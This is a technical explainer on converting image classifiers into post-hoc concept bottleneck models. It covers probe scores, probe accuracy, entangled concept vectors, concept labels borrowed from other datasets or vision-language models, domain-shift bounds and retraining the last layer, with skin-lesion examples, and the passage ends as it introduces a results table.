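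$$s_{\text{veil}} = \frac{3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1}{1^2 + 1^2} = 2, \qquad s_{\text{streaks}} = \frac{3 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot 1}{(-1)^2 + 1^2} = -1$$

The formula uses the probe's vector but drops its intercept $b_k$, so the two scores alone don't establish that the lesion has a veil and no streaks. The probe's boundary lies at a score of $-b_k / \|v_k\|^2$, which is zero only if the intercept is zero. If the veil probe had an intercept of −5, its boundary would be at 2.5, and the lesion's score of 2 would mean "no veil". If the streaks probe had an intercept of 3, its boundary would be at −1.5, and the lesion's score of −1 would mean "streaks".

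Omitting the intercept does not harm the predictions, since the last layer has its own intercept that can absorb any constant shift. It does matter to anyone who reads the scores, or who sets one to zero believing that zero means "absent". Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, give the form that most CBMs use, $\sigma(v_k \cdot f(x) + b_k)$, which keeps the intercept and produces scores between 0 and 1, with the boundary at 0.5.

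PCBM scores also have no common scale. Doubling $v_k$ leaves its direction unchanged but halves every score, and the length of an SVM's vector depends on $C$ and on the width of the gap between the classes. A score of 2 may therefore represent very different amounts of evidence for veils and for streaks. Dividing each concept's scores by their standard deviation over the training images would make them easier to compare.

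Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the scores as a projection of $f(x)$ onto the space that the concept vectors span. The description is exact when the vectors are perpendicular, as in the example. Multiplying each vector by its score and adding the results gives $2\,(1, 1) - 1\,(-1, 1) = (3, 1)$, the original features.

Now let the streaks vector be $(0, 1)$, which is 45 degrees from the veil vector. The separate scores are 2 and 1, and adding up the vectors gives $2\,(1, 1) + 1\,(0, 1) = (2, 3)$, a different point. The two vectors overlap, and the separate scores count the shared part twice. A true orthogonal projection works out all the coefficients together. With the concept vectors as the rows of a matrix $V$, they are

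$$(V V^{\top})^{-1}\, V f(x)$$

which here gives 3 for veils and −2 for streaks. The number for streaks has changed sign, although neither the image nor the streaks vector has changed. The separate score measures how far the features reach along the streaks direction, and the joint coefficient measures what is left for streaks once veils have accounted for their share.

If no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear last layer can convert one set of scores into the other, so both allow the same predictions. The weights on the concepts will differ, and corrections will have different effects, because a user who changes only the separate veil score leaves the shared part in the streaks score.

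### How accurate probes are

Koh and colleagues compared linear probes with CBMs on the knee x-rays as well as on the birds. The knee concepts are grades, so they measured root mean square error, which was 0.68 for the best probe and 0.53 for the CBMs. The average correlation between predicted and true grades was 0.72 for the probe and 0.84 for the CBMs. Squaring these correlations shows that the probe accounted for about half of the variation in the grades and the CBMs for about 70 percent.

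On the bird concepts, the probes made about three times as many errors as the CBMs, and their F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the CBMs. F1 combines the proportion of detections that are correct with the proportion of true cases that the model detects. It is more informative than the error rate for rare traits, because a detector that always outputs "absent" makes few errors but has an F1 of zero.

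Koh and colleagues also probed a self-explaining neural network, a design whose training encourages interpretable features without specifying any concepts. The probes' error on the knee x-rays was again 0.68. They conclude that someone who knows in advance which concepts matter should train the network on them. This is sound advice, but following it requires concept labels, and conversion is mainly for people who lack them.

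In later work, the gap between probes and CBMs varied widely. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so PCBM's missing intercept and arbitrary scale don't affect it.

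| Data | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, jointly trained CBM | AUPR, linear probe | AUPR, jointly trained CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.710 | 0.835 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest x-rays) | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.170 | 0.224 |

The near-perfect result on AwA2 is less impressive than it looks because the dataset's 85 attributes are labelled by species, so every zebra photograph has the same labels. If a network can already tell the species apart, a probe only has to learn which species share an attribute. A probe for veils or streaks cannot rely on the diagnosis in this way.

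On the chest x-rays, the two AUROC values are nearly equal, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) favours the CBM. AUPR reflects how many of the highest-scoring images have the concept, and it is sensitive to false alarms when the concept is rare. For rare medical findings, AUROC alone can make a probe look more useful than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 x-rays show a fracture and 40 healthy ones score higher than all 20. The AUROC is still 0.96, because each fracture outranks 940 of the 980 healthy x-rays, but two thirds of the 60 highest-scoring x-rays are false alarms.

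Laguna and colleagues also built a post-hoc CBM modelled on PCBM and similar methods. On the x-rays, its concept scores had an AUROC of 0.707 and an AUPR of 0.154, both lower than those of the separate linear probe. Probe quality evidently depends on how the probe is fitted as well as on the features.

### What holds a probe back

A probe cannot recover information that the backbone has discarded. If two images produce the same features, every probe gives them the same score. A network trained to sort lesions into benign and malignant may discard a detail that does not help with the diagnosis, even if a dermatologist would notice it at once.

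Information about a concept can fade gradually from layer to layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fitted vectors for textures after each of its four blocks. They ranked the textures by how early and how well the network learned them. "Wave" came first in the first block, second in the next and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. Textures were generally easier to find in the early and middle layers. Post-hoc CBMs usually use the final features, which are best for the task but can be a poor choice for detecting textures.

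Sometimes the frozen features contain information about a concept, but not in a form that a linear probe can use. For example, a feature might increase with the diameter of a lesion, and the concept might be "medium-sized". A linear probe on this feature can set only one cut-off, so it can't separate medium-sized lesions from both small and large ones.

A non-linear probe would solve this, but it can build a concept from features that the network itself never combined, so its success is weaker evidence of what the network has learned. Schwalbe's definition of concept analysis specifies simple models for a related reason, to avoid adding much complexity that people cannot interpret. A non-linear probe also has no single vector $v_k$ to put into the score formula.

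Probes also depend on the number and balance of labels. In tests on three networks, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with more than 60 examples per concept, and they recommend at least that many, slightly more than PCBM's 50. A probe fitted to 95 negative examples and 5 positive ones can be 95 percent accurate on them without ever detecting the concept. Using equal numbers of each prevents this, but accuracy on a balanced set is a poor guide to how many false alarms the probe will produce in practice when the concept is rare.

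A different fitting method will not necessarily help. On chest x-rays, Schmalwasser and colleagues compared averaged vectors, an SVM and a sparse logistic regression, which had accuracies of 0.72, 0.71 and 0.72. When three methods perform this similarly, the limit probably lies in the features or the labels. The labels here came from software that searched radiologists' reports for mentions of each concept.

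### Vectors that stand for more than their names

Even an accurate probe may detect a mixture of concepts. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, which let them control how often two properties occurred together. They trained one network on images where all combinations were equally common, another where only triangles could be red, and a third where red and triangle always occurred together. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a slight one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as each was to itself.

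Mutually exclusive concepts also affect each other's vectors. Each shape had only one colour, and the vectors for different colours often pointed partly in opposite directions. A high score for "red" then also means "not blue" and "not green". This is reasonable as a prediction, but it complicates corrections, much as duplicate concepts do.

Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors entangled and show how they can mislead. Their second network had to recognise striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant, and it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained them. They applied a standard test that measures how often a small step along a concept vector raises the network's score for a class. By this measure, "red" appeared important for recognising striped triangles. The network was probably not using colour, and the red vector also partly represented "triangle".

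The meaning of a vector also depends on its layer. Nicolson and colleagues proved that adding a vector in one layer always has the same effect as adding another vector in a later layer only if the layers in between compute a linear function plus a periodic function whose period is exactly the earlier vector. This is unlikely in a real network. In a ResNet-50, even a later-layer vector optimised to match the earlier vector for "striped" did not match its effect exactly.

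Accurate probes can therefore lead to contradictory conclusions. For one class of artificial images, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class in one layer and against it in the next, although the shape probes were over 93 percent accurate in every layer. A post-hoc CBM that uses a single layer avoids visible contradictions of this kind, but its concept of "striped" is specific to that layer, and a builder who picks another layer gets a different one.

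A concept vector can also encode where the concept appears in the example images. In a melanoma network, the vector for "dark borders" mostly responded to the top of the picture. When Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the example images, the probe became more accurate, which suggests a bias in the examples. Networks that average their final features over the whole image, as ResNet-50 does, lose most of this positional information before a post-hoc CBM uses the features.

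Results from the same melanoma network suggest that clinical concepts may also be hard to probe in the lesion classifier. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma, then fitted probes for 12 clinical concepts, using 70 images per concept from derm7pt, the collection that also supplied PCBM's dermatology concepts. With random images as negative examples, these probes were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, when guessing would give 50 percent. Probes for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which have nothing to do with the disease, reached 80 to 90 percent.

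Nicolson and colleagues tried to improve the clinical probes by using as negatives only images in which dermatologists had marked the concept as absent. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent, but the vectors for opposite concepts became more alike. The vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. They suspect that because the two probes shared negatives, both learned to separate lesions with vascular structures from lesions without any, and that training gave them little signal for telling regular structures from irregular ones. They concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could support meaningful tests of the network.

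These accuracies come from one backbone, and PCBM's lesion model used another, so its probes may have been more accurate. The check is easy enough to run on any conversion. Nicolson and colleagues advise comparing the vectors of concepts whose relation is known in advance. If the vectors for regular and irregular streaks point in the same direction, at least one of the two probes has probably learned something other than the concept it is named for.

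## Concept labels taken from other datasets or models

The task's own images rarely have concept labels, so the builder usually either fits the probes on a different dataset that people have annotated or labels the task's images with a vision-language model, which relates images to text. With either method, a probe can respond to something other than its concept on the task's images.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues took concept labels from another dataset in every experiment except the one on birds. They applied the derm7pt probes to HAM10000 and a third collection of lesion images, and also used the Broden probes on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes.

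### Labels written by a model

Oikarinen and colleagues took the second route with their label-free CBM. For concept $k$, they multiply CLIP's vector for the concept's name by its vector for each training image, which gives a list $p_k$ of how well the name matches each one. Oikarinen and colleagues then choose the concept vector $v_k$ so that the probe's own list of scores, $q_k$, rises and falls with CLIP's. They standardise both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry and maximise the cosine similarity:

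$$\text{sim}(q_k, p_k) = \frac{\bar q_k^{\,3} \cdot \bar p_k^{\,3}}{\|\bar q_k^{\,3}\|\,\|\bar p_k^{\,3}\|}$$

Cubing gives the strongest matches the most influence. An image three standard deviations above the average gets a value of 27, compared with 1 for an image one standard deviation above. In a test on the output units of an ImageNet network, whose correct names are known, the measure identified the right name 63 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for ordinary cosine similarity.

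Oikarinen and colleagues' method uses CLIP only for labelling, so the frozen backbone can be any image network, which PCBM's text vectors do not allow. The conversion took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics card. The last of the method's five filters drops every concept for which the similarity between the probe and CLIP is below 0.45 on held-out images. Because the filter compares the probe with CLIP rather than the truth, a probe that reproduces CLIP's mistakes, such as labelling lamp glare as a veil, can pass.

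Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, object that concept scores learned from CLIP often don't match the image. They say this is partly because CLIP's image and text vectors are not well aligned, so the similarities between them carry unintended information. They instead use Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes and gives the box a confidence value. A concept counts as present if at least one of its boxes exceeds a confidence threshold. Concepts that never get a box, such as "loud music", are removed. Cropping an image to one box also gives an extra training example of that concept alone.

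VLG-CBM can label visible concepts as absent because it prompts the detector only with the concepts that a language model listed for the image's class. If "red head" is on the list for one woodpecker but missing from the list for another red-headed bird, VLG-CBM labels "red head" as absent in every photograph of the second bird, even when the red head is visible.

A third option is to ask a chat model that accepts images whether each concept is present. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) did this with a small version of LLaVA. They compared its answers, along with labels from CLIP and Grounding DINO, with human annotations. Precision is the share of "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds.

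| Source of labels | Rendered 3D shapes: precision / recall | Celebrity faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No model was best on all three datasets. The worst results came from the simplest pictures, computer renderings whose every colour and shape a person could name at once. Debole and colleagues suspect that these images are too unlike the photographs the models were trained on. Skin lesions under a dermatoscope are also unusual images, so a good result on birds is weak evidence of how well a model would label veils. The models are also small by current standards. Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to label better but require much more computation.

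### What makes a probe faithful

In their 2026 paper on faithfulness, Schmalwasser and colleagues define what a borrowed label ought to achieve. Let $P_{\text{task}}$ be the distribution of the task's images together with their true concept values $c_k$. A probe is faithful if its parameters $\theta$ minimise the expected loss on that distribution:

$$\theta_k = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,c_k)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\, L\big(s_k(x;\theta),\, c_k\big) \,\big]$$

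In other words, no other probe of the same kind using the same features would predict the concept better on the task's own images. This does not depend on the accuracy of the final diagnosis.

A faithful probe may still be inaccurate, because the frozen features limit how well it can predict the concept. Users also need probes to be accurate, so faithfulness in this sense is a minimum requirement.

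Borrowed concept labels can cause different problems depending on their source. An auxiliary dataset provides correct labels, but for images from outside the target task. A vision-language model can label the task's own images, though some of those labels may be wrong.

### When the labelled images look different

Suppose the derm7pt photographs are brighter than the HAM10000 ones. The difference in brightness doesn't affect whether a lesion has a veil, but it changes the features of a typical image, so a boundary that separated lesions with and without a veil on derm7pt may be in the wrong place for HAM10000. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same.

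Schmalwasser and colleagues limit the damage with a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $R_{\text{aux}}$ be the probe's error rate on the auxiliary dataset and $R_{\text{task}}$ its error rate on the task's images. Then, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{task}} \;\le\; R_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d + \Omega + R^{*}$$

The divergence $d$ measures the difference between the two sets of images that probes of this kind can detect. The term $\Omega$ accounts for the error in estimating $d$ from limited samples and shrinks as the samples grow. $R^{*}$ is the lowest total error across both datasets that any single probe could achieve.

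The proof takes three steps. Let $g$ be the probe that achieves $R^{*}$.

1. Whenever the fitted probe is wrong about a task image, either $g$ is wrong too or the two probes disagree. So $R_{\text{task}}$ is at most the error of $g$ on the task plus the rate at which the probes disagree there.
2. By definition, $d$ is twice the largest gap between the datasets in how often any two probes disagree. The disagreement on the task's images is therefore at most the disagreement on the auxiliary images plus $\tfrac{1}{2}d$.
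3. On the auxiliary images, two probes can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement is at most $R_{\text{aux}}$ plus the error of $g$ there.

Adding these up gives the bound, apart from $\Omega$.

To estimate $d$, one trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gives the recipe: label every auxiliary image 0 and every task image 1, train on part of the mixture, and measure the error rate $\varepsilon$ on the rest. The estimate is

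$$\hat d = 2\,(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

Computing the divergence requires no concept labels from the task. The divergence is 0 when the classifier can only guess ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) and 2 when it never makes a mistake.

The formula is better for comparing datasets than for predicting an error rate. With $R_{\text{aux}} = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the first two terms of the bound add up to 0.22, which is informative. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ they add up to 0.92, which rules out almost nothing. A large divergence doesn't prove that the probe fails, since the classifier may separate the datasets by something a veil probe might ignore, such as the colour of the picture's border. A linear estimate of $d$ can also be too low, because $d$ depends on where two probes disagree, and a single linear classifier can't represent that pattern.

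The last term of the bound is harder to deal with. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as impossible to estimate, and *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that there are no guarantees if it is large. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible on the grounds that the concept means the same thing in both datasets. That is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that one linear probe can fit both datasets and that the people who labelled them applied the same definition. The second assumption is doubtful for the kind of concept that makes conversion attractive, since dermatologists disagree about veils.

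### Random and systematic label errors

A vision-language model labels the task's own images, so covariate shift is no longer a problem, but the labels may be wrong. Let $\tilde c_k$ be the surrogate label, $c_k$ the true one, and $\delta_k = \tilde c_k - c_k$ the error. For a linear probe trained with squared error or as a logistic regression, the gradient of the loss is proportional to the average of (prediction minus label) times the features. Training stops where this is zero for the surrogate labels:

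$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s_k - \tilde c_k)\, f(x)\big] = 0$$

Here $s_k$ is the probe's predicted value. To find out whether the same weights are also best for the true labels, one computes the gradient with $c_k$ in place of $\tilde c_k$ and splits it in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s_k - c_k)\, f(x)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s_k - \tilde c_k)\, f(x)\big]}_{0} + \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_k\, f(x)\big]$$

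Only the last term remains. The loss has no false minima, so the probe is faithful exactly when the product of the label error and each feature averages to zero. This holds for perfect labels and for imperfect labels whose errors are unrelated to the features. It fails in an example from Schmalwasser and colleagues, where a model predicts a boat whenever it detects water. The model's errors are correlated with the features for water, so the probe learns to respond to water.

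A small invented case shows how much this matters. Suppose the network has one feature for veils and one for glare, both either 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common. One source of labels reports a veil whenever there is a veil or glare. Another flips a quarter of the true labels at random. Both are wrong on 25 percent of the images. A linear regression fitted to each set of labels gives these scores:

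| Image | True label | Score after systematic errors | Score after random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veil and glare | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Veil only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Glare only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe fitted to random errors classifies every image correctly. The other probe gives glare the same weight as a veil and misclassifies every image that has only glare. Adding more images with the same kind of labels would not correct this.

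In this example, the errors do not fully average out. Random flips mark present concepts as absent and absent ones as present, so the errors are not entirely unrelated to the features. They pull all the scores towards the middle, here from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75. The order of the images and the cut-off stay unchanged, and a retrained last layer can undo the change of scale, but the probe is not quite faithful by the strict definition.

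Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the correlation between label errors and features for CLIP, Grounding DINO and DINOv3, a newer image model that they used in the same way as CLIP. On both artificial images and the first 50 bird concepts, all three models produced many significant correlations, while randomly flipped labels produced about as many as expected by chance. VLG-CBM prompts with the class's own list of concepts, which should make errors that correlate with the features more likely, since a good network's features encode the class.

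### A test with known answers

Checking how well probes measure their concepts requires images whose concepts are known for certain. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a dataset of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes from Nicolson and colleagues' study. They trained a small convolutional network on images with several objects and froze it. The new task was to classify images of a single object, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes.

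They fitted PCBM's probes on four sets of images with correct labels. The first came from the task. The second showed several objects that all had the concept, and the third showed several objects, at least one of which had it. The fourth was visually quite different, for example abstract striped patterns instead of striped objects. For the surrogate labels, they trained label-free CBMs and a VLG-CBM on the task's images, and added a run in which they randomly flipped 25 percent of the true labels.

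Each model then got two last layers. One was trained on the probes' scores as usual. The other was a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the correct class, so it works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy, own training data | Concept accuracy, task images | Class accuracy, retrained layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
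| Task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Out-of-domain patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels, 25% flipped | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

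Probes fitted on the out-of-domain patterns scored 0.98 on their own data, and the finished model classified every object correctly, so a builder would have had no warning of a problem. It showed only under the fixed rule, which classified 21 percent of objects correctly. The retrained layer can learn any consistent relation between scores and classes, even a wrong one, which is also why random directions do well in the same paper.

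The results with flipped labels agree with the derivation. The probes matched only 75 percent of their training labels, the most that could be expected when a quarter of those labels were flipped at random, but they were 98 percent correct about the true concepts. Grounding DINO's labels led to 4 percent accuracy under the fixed rule, barely above the 3 percent expected from guessing.

Concept accuracy does not always predict how accurately the fixed rule assigns classes. Probes built from pictures in which all objects share the concept were only 70 percent accurate, but the fixed rule reached 99 percent with them. Their vectors were almost identical to the true ones (cosine similarity 0.97), so the scores were probably in the right order but the cut-offs were wrong. With Grounding DINO, 85 percent of the concept predictions were correct, but almost all the classes were wrong. A single object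 has one colour and one texture, so a probe that nearly always outputs "absent" is usually right. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector recognised most of these concepts poorly, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly.

They also compared each vector with the true direction, but this is less useful for the surrogate labels because a low similarity alone does not show that a probe has failed. The similarity was 0.02 for Grounding DINO, but it was also 0.02 for the flipped labels, where the probes worked. In a network with many overlapping features, very different vectors can sort the same images correctly.

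The experiment used artificial shapes on white backgrounds, which are very different from the photographs that vision-language models learn from. Debole and colleagues found Grounding DINO's labels equally poor on rendered shapes but very good on birds, so the 4 percent figure is weak evidence of how it would do on photographs. The experiment does show that a converted model can have perfect task accuracy with nearly meaningless concepts. It doesn't show how often that happens with lesions or x-rays, where the fixed-rule test would require true concept labels and a known rule for the diagnosis.

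### What a builder can check

For probes from an auxiliary dataset, the divergence is the most practical check. One runs both sets of images through the frozen backbone, trains a linear classifier to tell them apart, and computes $\hat d$. In the Elements experiment, the divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the change in the probes' error between datasets. A builder with two candidate datasets can reasonably choose the one with the lower divergence if the datasets are similar in size and the probes do about equally well on held-out images from each.

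In a second test, on real photographs, Schmalwasser and colleagues matched bird concepts to Broden's, such as "bill" to "beak", and found a correlation above 0.85 between divergence and error. But the test covers only two datasets in four pairings, two of which pair a dataset with itself. They also took the positive examples from one dataset and the negative ones from the other. When these are different datasets, a probe can separate its training examples by features specific to each dataset, without detecting beaks. Part of the correlation would then come from the test's design. A builder can avoid this problem by taking positive and negative examples from the same source.

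There is no equivalent for labels from a vision-language model, because measuring their errors requires the true labels. The proposed correlation score is a weak guide. On the Elements images, it averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Lower is better, so Grounding DINO would be the preferred choice, but it did worst under the fixed rule.

The remaining option is to label a small random sample of the task's images by hand. With 100 images, an estimated accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch a useless probe. Rare concepts need a larger sample, since 100 images may contain only a few positive cases. It is also worth inspecting the mistakes. If most of the images where the probe wrongly detects a veil show glare, the errors are systematic.

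The same labels can also train better probes. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, compared models that rely on vision-language labels with one that spreads human labels from 340 images to similar images in the feature space of CLIP or DINOv3. On skin lesions, the 340 images were 4.8 percent of the training set. Concept AUROC with the human labels was 0.88 using CLIP's features and 0.92 using DINOv3's, against 0.50 to 0.57 for the three models without them. A CBM trained on labels for every image reached 0.91. However, the "concepts" in this dataset were seven types of lesion, so the result does not show that 340 images are enough for visual features such as veils or streaks. The method uses Gaussian processes, which also estimate how uncertain each label is, but an ordinary linear probe on DINOv3's features did about as well on the lesions.

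## Retraining the last layer on the concept scores

The probes score each of the task's training images on every concept. The builder then fits the new last layer to predict the diagnosis from these scores.

### The objective

Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a linear classifier for the new layer. Let $s(x)$ be the $K$ concept scores of an image, $M$ the number of classes, and $w$ the weights, one for each pair of concept and class. The backbone and the concept vectors stay fixed, so training adjusts only $w$ and the intercepts $b$:

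$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(w^{\top} s(x_i) + b,\; y_i\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K M}\Big(\alpha\,\|w\|_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\|w\|_2^2\Big)$$

The first term is the task loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. If the model gives a lesion a 0.38 probability of being malignant, the loss is 0.97 when the lesion is malignant and 0.48 when it is benign.

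The second term is the elastic-net penalty, which grows as the weights get larger. It combines the sum of the weights' absolute values, $\|w\|_1$, with the sum of their squares, $\|w\|_2^2$. For two weights of 0.8 and 1.2, these sums are 2.0 and 2.08. PCBM sets $\alpha$ to 0.99 in every experiment, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the absolute values. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's overall strength, and dividing by $KM$ averages it over the weights. With 112 concepts and 200 bird species, there are 22,400 weights.

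Penalizing the absolute values of the weights makes the layer sparse because it sets small weights to exactly zero, whereas penalizing their squares only shrinks them. Suppose the task loss is smallest at $w = a$ and grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$ on either side. Adding $0.3\,|w|$ moves the best weight 0.3 closer to zero, or to zero if it was already within 0.3, so $a = 1.2$ becomes 0.9 and $a = 0.2$ becomes 0. Adding $0.3\,w^2$ instead divides the best weight by 1.6, giving 0.75 and 0.125.

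At one percent of the penalty, the squared weights matter mostly when two solutions are otherwise equally good. If two concepts always had identical scores, weights of 0.8 and 0 would give the same predictions as 0.4 and 0.4, and the absolute values would add up to 0.8 either way. The squares add up to 0.64 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the weight is split evenly between the two concepts.

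PCBM's concept scores have no common scale, and this biases the selection. A concept with smaller scores needs a larger weight to have the same effect, so it receives a larger penalty and may be dropped however useful it is for the diagnosis. Standardising the scores before fitting the layer removes this bias.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tune $\lambda$ on a held-out part of the training set. In the notes to their code, they call the search for a good balance between regularisation and readability "a bit tedious". They suggest looking at the concept weights while varying both $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. Their final settings vary widely. For the two skin-lesion collections, which share the same eight concepts, $\lambda$ was 2.0 on HAM10000 and 0.001 on ISIC, so there is no reason to expect the two layers to be equally sparse.

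The last layer does not have to be linear. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention a decision tree as an alternative, and a tree could represent the rule "malignant with either sign but not both," which a linear layer cannot.

Another way to shorten explanations, used by Stammer and colleagues, is to order the concepts from most to least useful and train the last layer with nested dropout, which repeatedly cuts the list off at a random point. The trained layer can then predict from only the first few concepts. It stops early on images where these give a confident prediction and uses more concepts on harder ones, whereas an elastic net uses the same set of non-zero weights for every image.

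### Reading the weights as an explanation

The two-feature lesion from the discussion of concept scores had $f(x) = (3, 1)$, a veil score of 2 and a streaks score of −1. Suppose training gives the veil a weight of 0.8, streaks a weight of 1.2 and the layer an intercept of −0.9. The malignancy logit, the number that the model turns into a probability, is

$$0.8 \cdot 2 + 1.2 \cdot (-1) - 0.9 = -0.5$$

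and the probability is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, so the prediction is "benign".

Each product in the sum is a contribution. The veil score contributes +1.6 and the streaks score contributes −1.2. These contributions show how the rule, whose weights are the same for every lesion, applied to this one. Because the streaks weight is 1.2, raising the streaks score by 1 while leaving the veil score alone multiplies the odds of "malignant" by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3.

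The contributions depend on where each score has its zero. With the probe intercepts from the earlier example, the boundaries lie at 2.5 for veils and −1.5 for streaks, so the lesion has streaks but no veil. Measured from these boundaries, the contributions are

$$0.8 \cdot (2 - 2.5) = -0.4, \qquad 1.2 \cdot (-1 + 1.5) = +0.6$$

and the intercept becomes −0.7. The logit is still −0.5, but both contributions have changed sign. In the first version, the veil appeared to be the evidence for cancer in a lesion where the probe had detected no veil. A builder who shows contributions to doctors should therefore measure them from the probe's boundary, or from an average lesion, and state which.

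To summarize the whole model, Yuksekgonul and colleagues list the three concepts with the largest weights for a class. On HAM10000, those for "benign" were typical pigment networks, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules. Both this list and the one for "malignant" fit medical knowledge. For the class "rose", the top three concepts were flower, thorns and red. On COCO-Stuff, the weights also reflected correlations in the training data, such as dining tables often appearing in photographs of wine glasses.

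Sparsity lets a reader check the whole explanation instead of only its first few lines. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), which reports accuracy at five contributing concepts, lists the concept contributions for skin lesion predictions. When a label-free CBM predicted "vascular lesion" for one image, the two main contributions were the absence of dryness or scaling (+1.16) and the absence of hair follicles (+1.09). The 30 concepts outside the top five added up to zero, so the list omits nothing from the total. A doctor may still wonder why these two absences should suggest a vascular lesion.

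A short list of concepts can still be useless. In the same comparison, a VLG-CBM relied mainly on the concept "cancer" to predict melanoma. Another model based the same diagnosis on "magnesium" and "ted", and its other 4,094 concepts contributed nothing.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect. One reason is that a change to the picture rarely moves a single score. Suppose someone retouches the lesion to make the veil fainter, and its features move from (3, 1) to (1, 1). The veil score falls from 2 to 1. With a weight of 0.8, that alone would lower the logit from −0.5 to −1.3. But the streaks score has meanwhile risen from −1 to 0, and the new logit is

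$$0.8 \cdot 1 + 1.2 \cdot 0 - 0.9 = -0.1$$

Fading the veil in the image raised the model's malignancy score, even though the veil has a positive weight. The weight describes how the last layer's output changes with the veil score when the other scores are held fixed. It doesn't describe how the output changes when the image is edited, and it is even less of a guide to what a veil does in the body.

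A concept's weight also depends on which other concepts are on the list. If irregular streaks often accompany an atypical pigment network, removing the pigment network from the list will usually raise the weight on streaks, because streaks then partly substitute for the missing concept. Comparing a concept's weights across two models with different lists is therefore a poor way to judge its importance for the disease.

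### Why accuracy falls, and by how much

A concept score is a linear function of the features, and the last layer is a linear function of the scores, so the two together are a linear function of the features:

$$w^{\top} s(x) + b = \Big(\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\|v_k\|^2}\, v_k\Big) \cdot f(x) + b$$

In the example this comes to $-0.2 f_1 + 1.0 f_2 - 0.9$. The original last layer has the same form, but its weight vector can have any direction, while the converted model's must be a combination of the concept vectors. With two features and two concept vectors that are not parallel, such combinations cover every direction, so the conversion loses no accuracy. With eight concepts and 2,048 features, almost no directions can be formed this way, and the converted model's accuracy depends on whether the useful ones can be. The formula doesn't use the concepts' names, and Schmalwasser and colleagues got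 competitive accuracy even from random directions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the conversion on six datasets in 2022. The table shows accuracy for the CIFAR datasets and the bird dataset, AUROC for the two lesion datasets (HAM10000 and ISIC), and mean average precision over 20 objects for COCO-Stuff. The last column shows results with the residual path described below.

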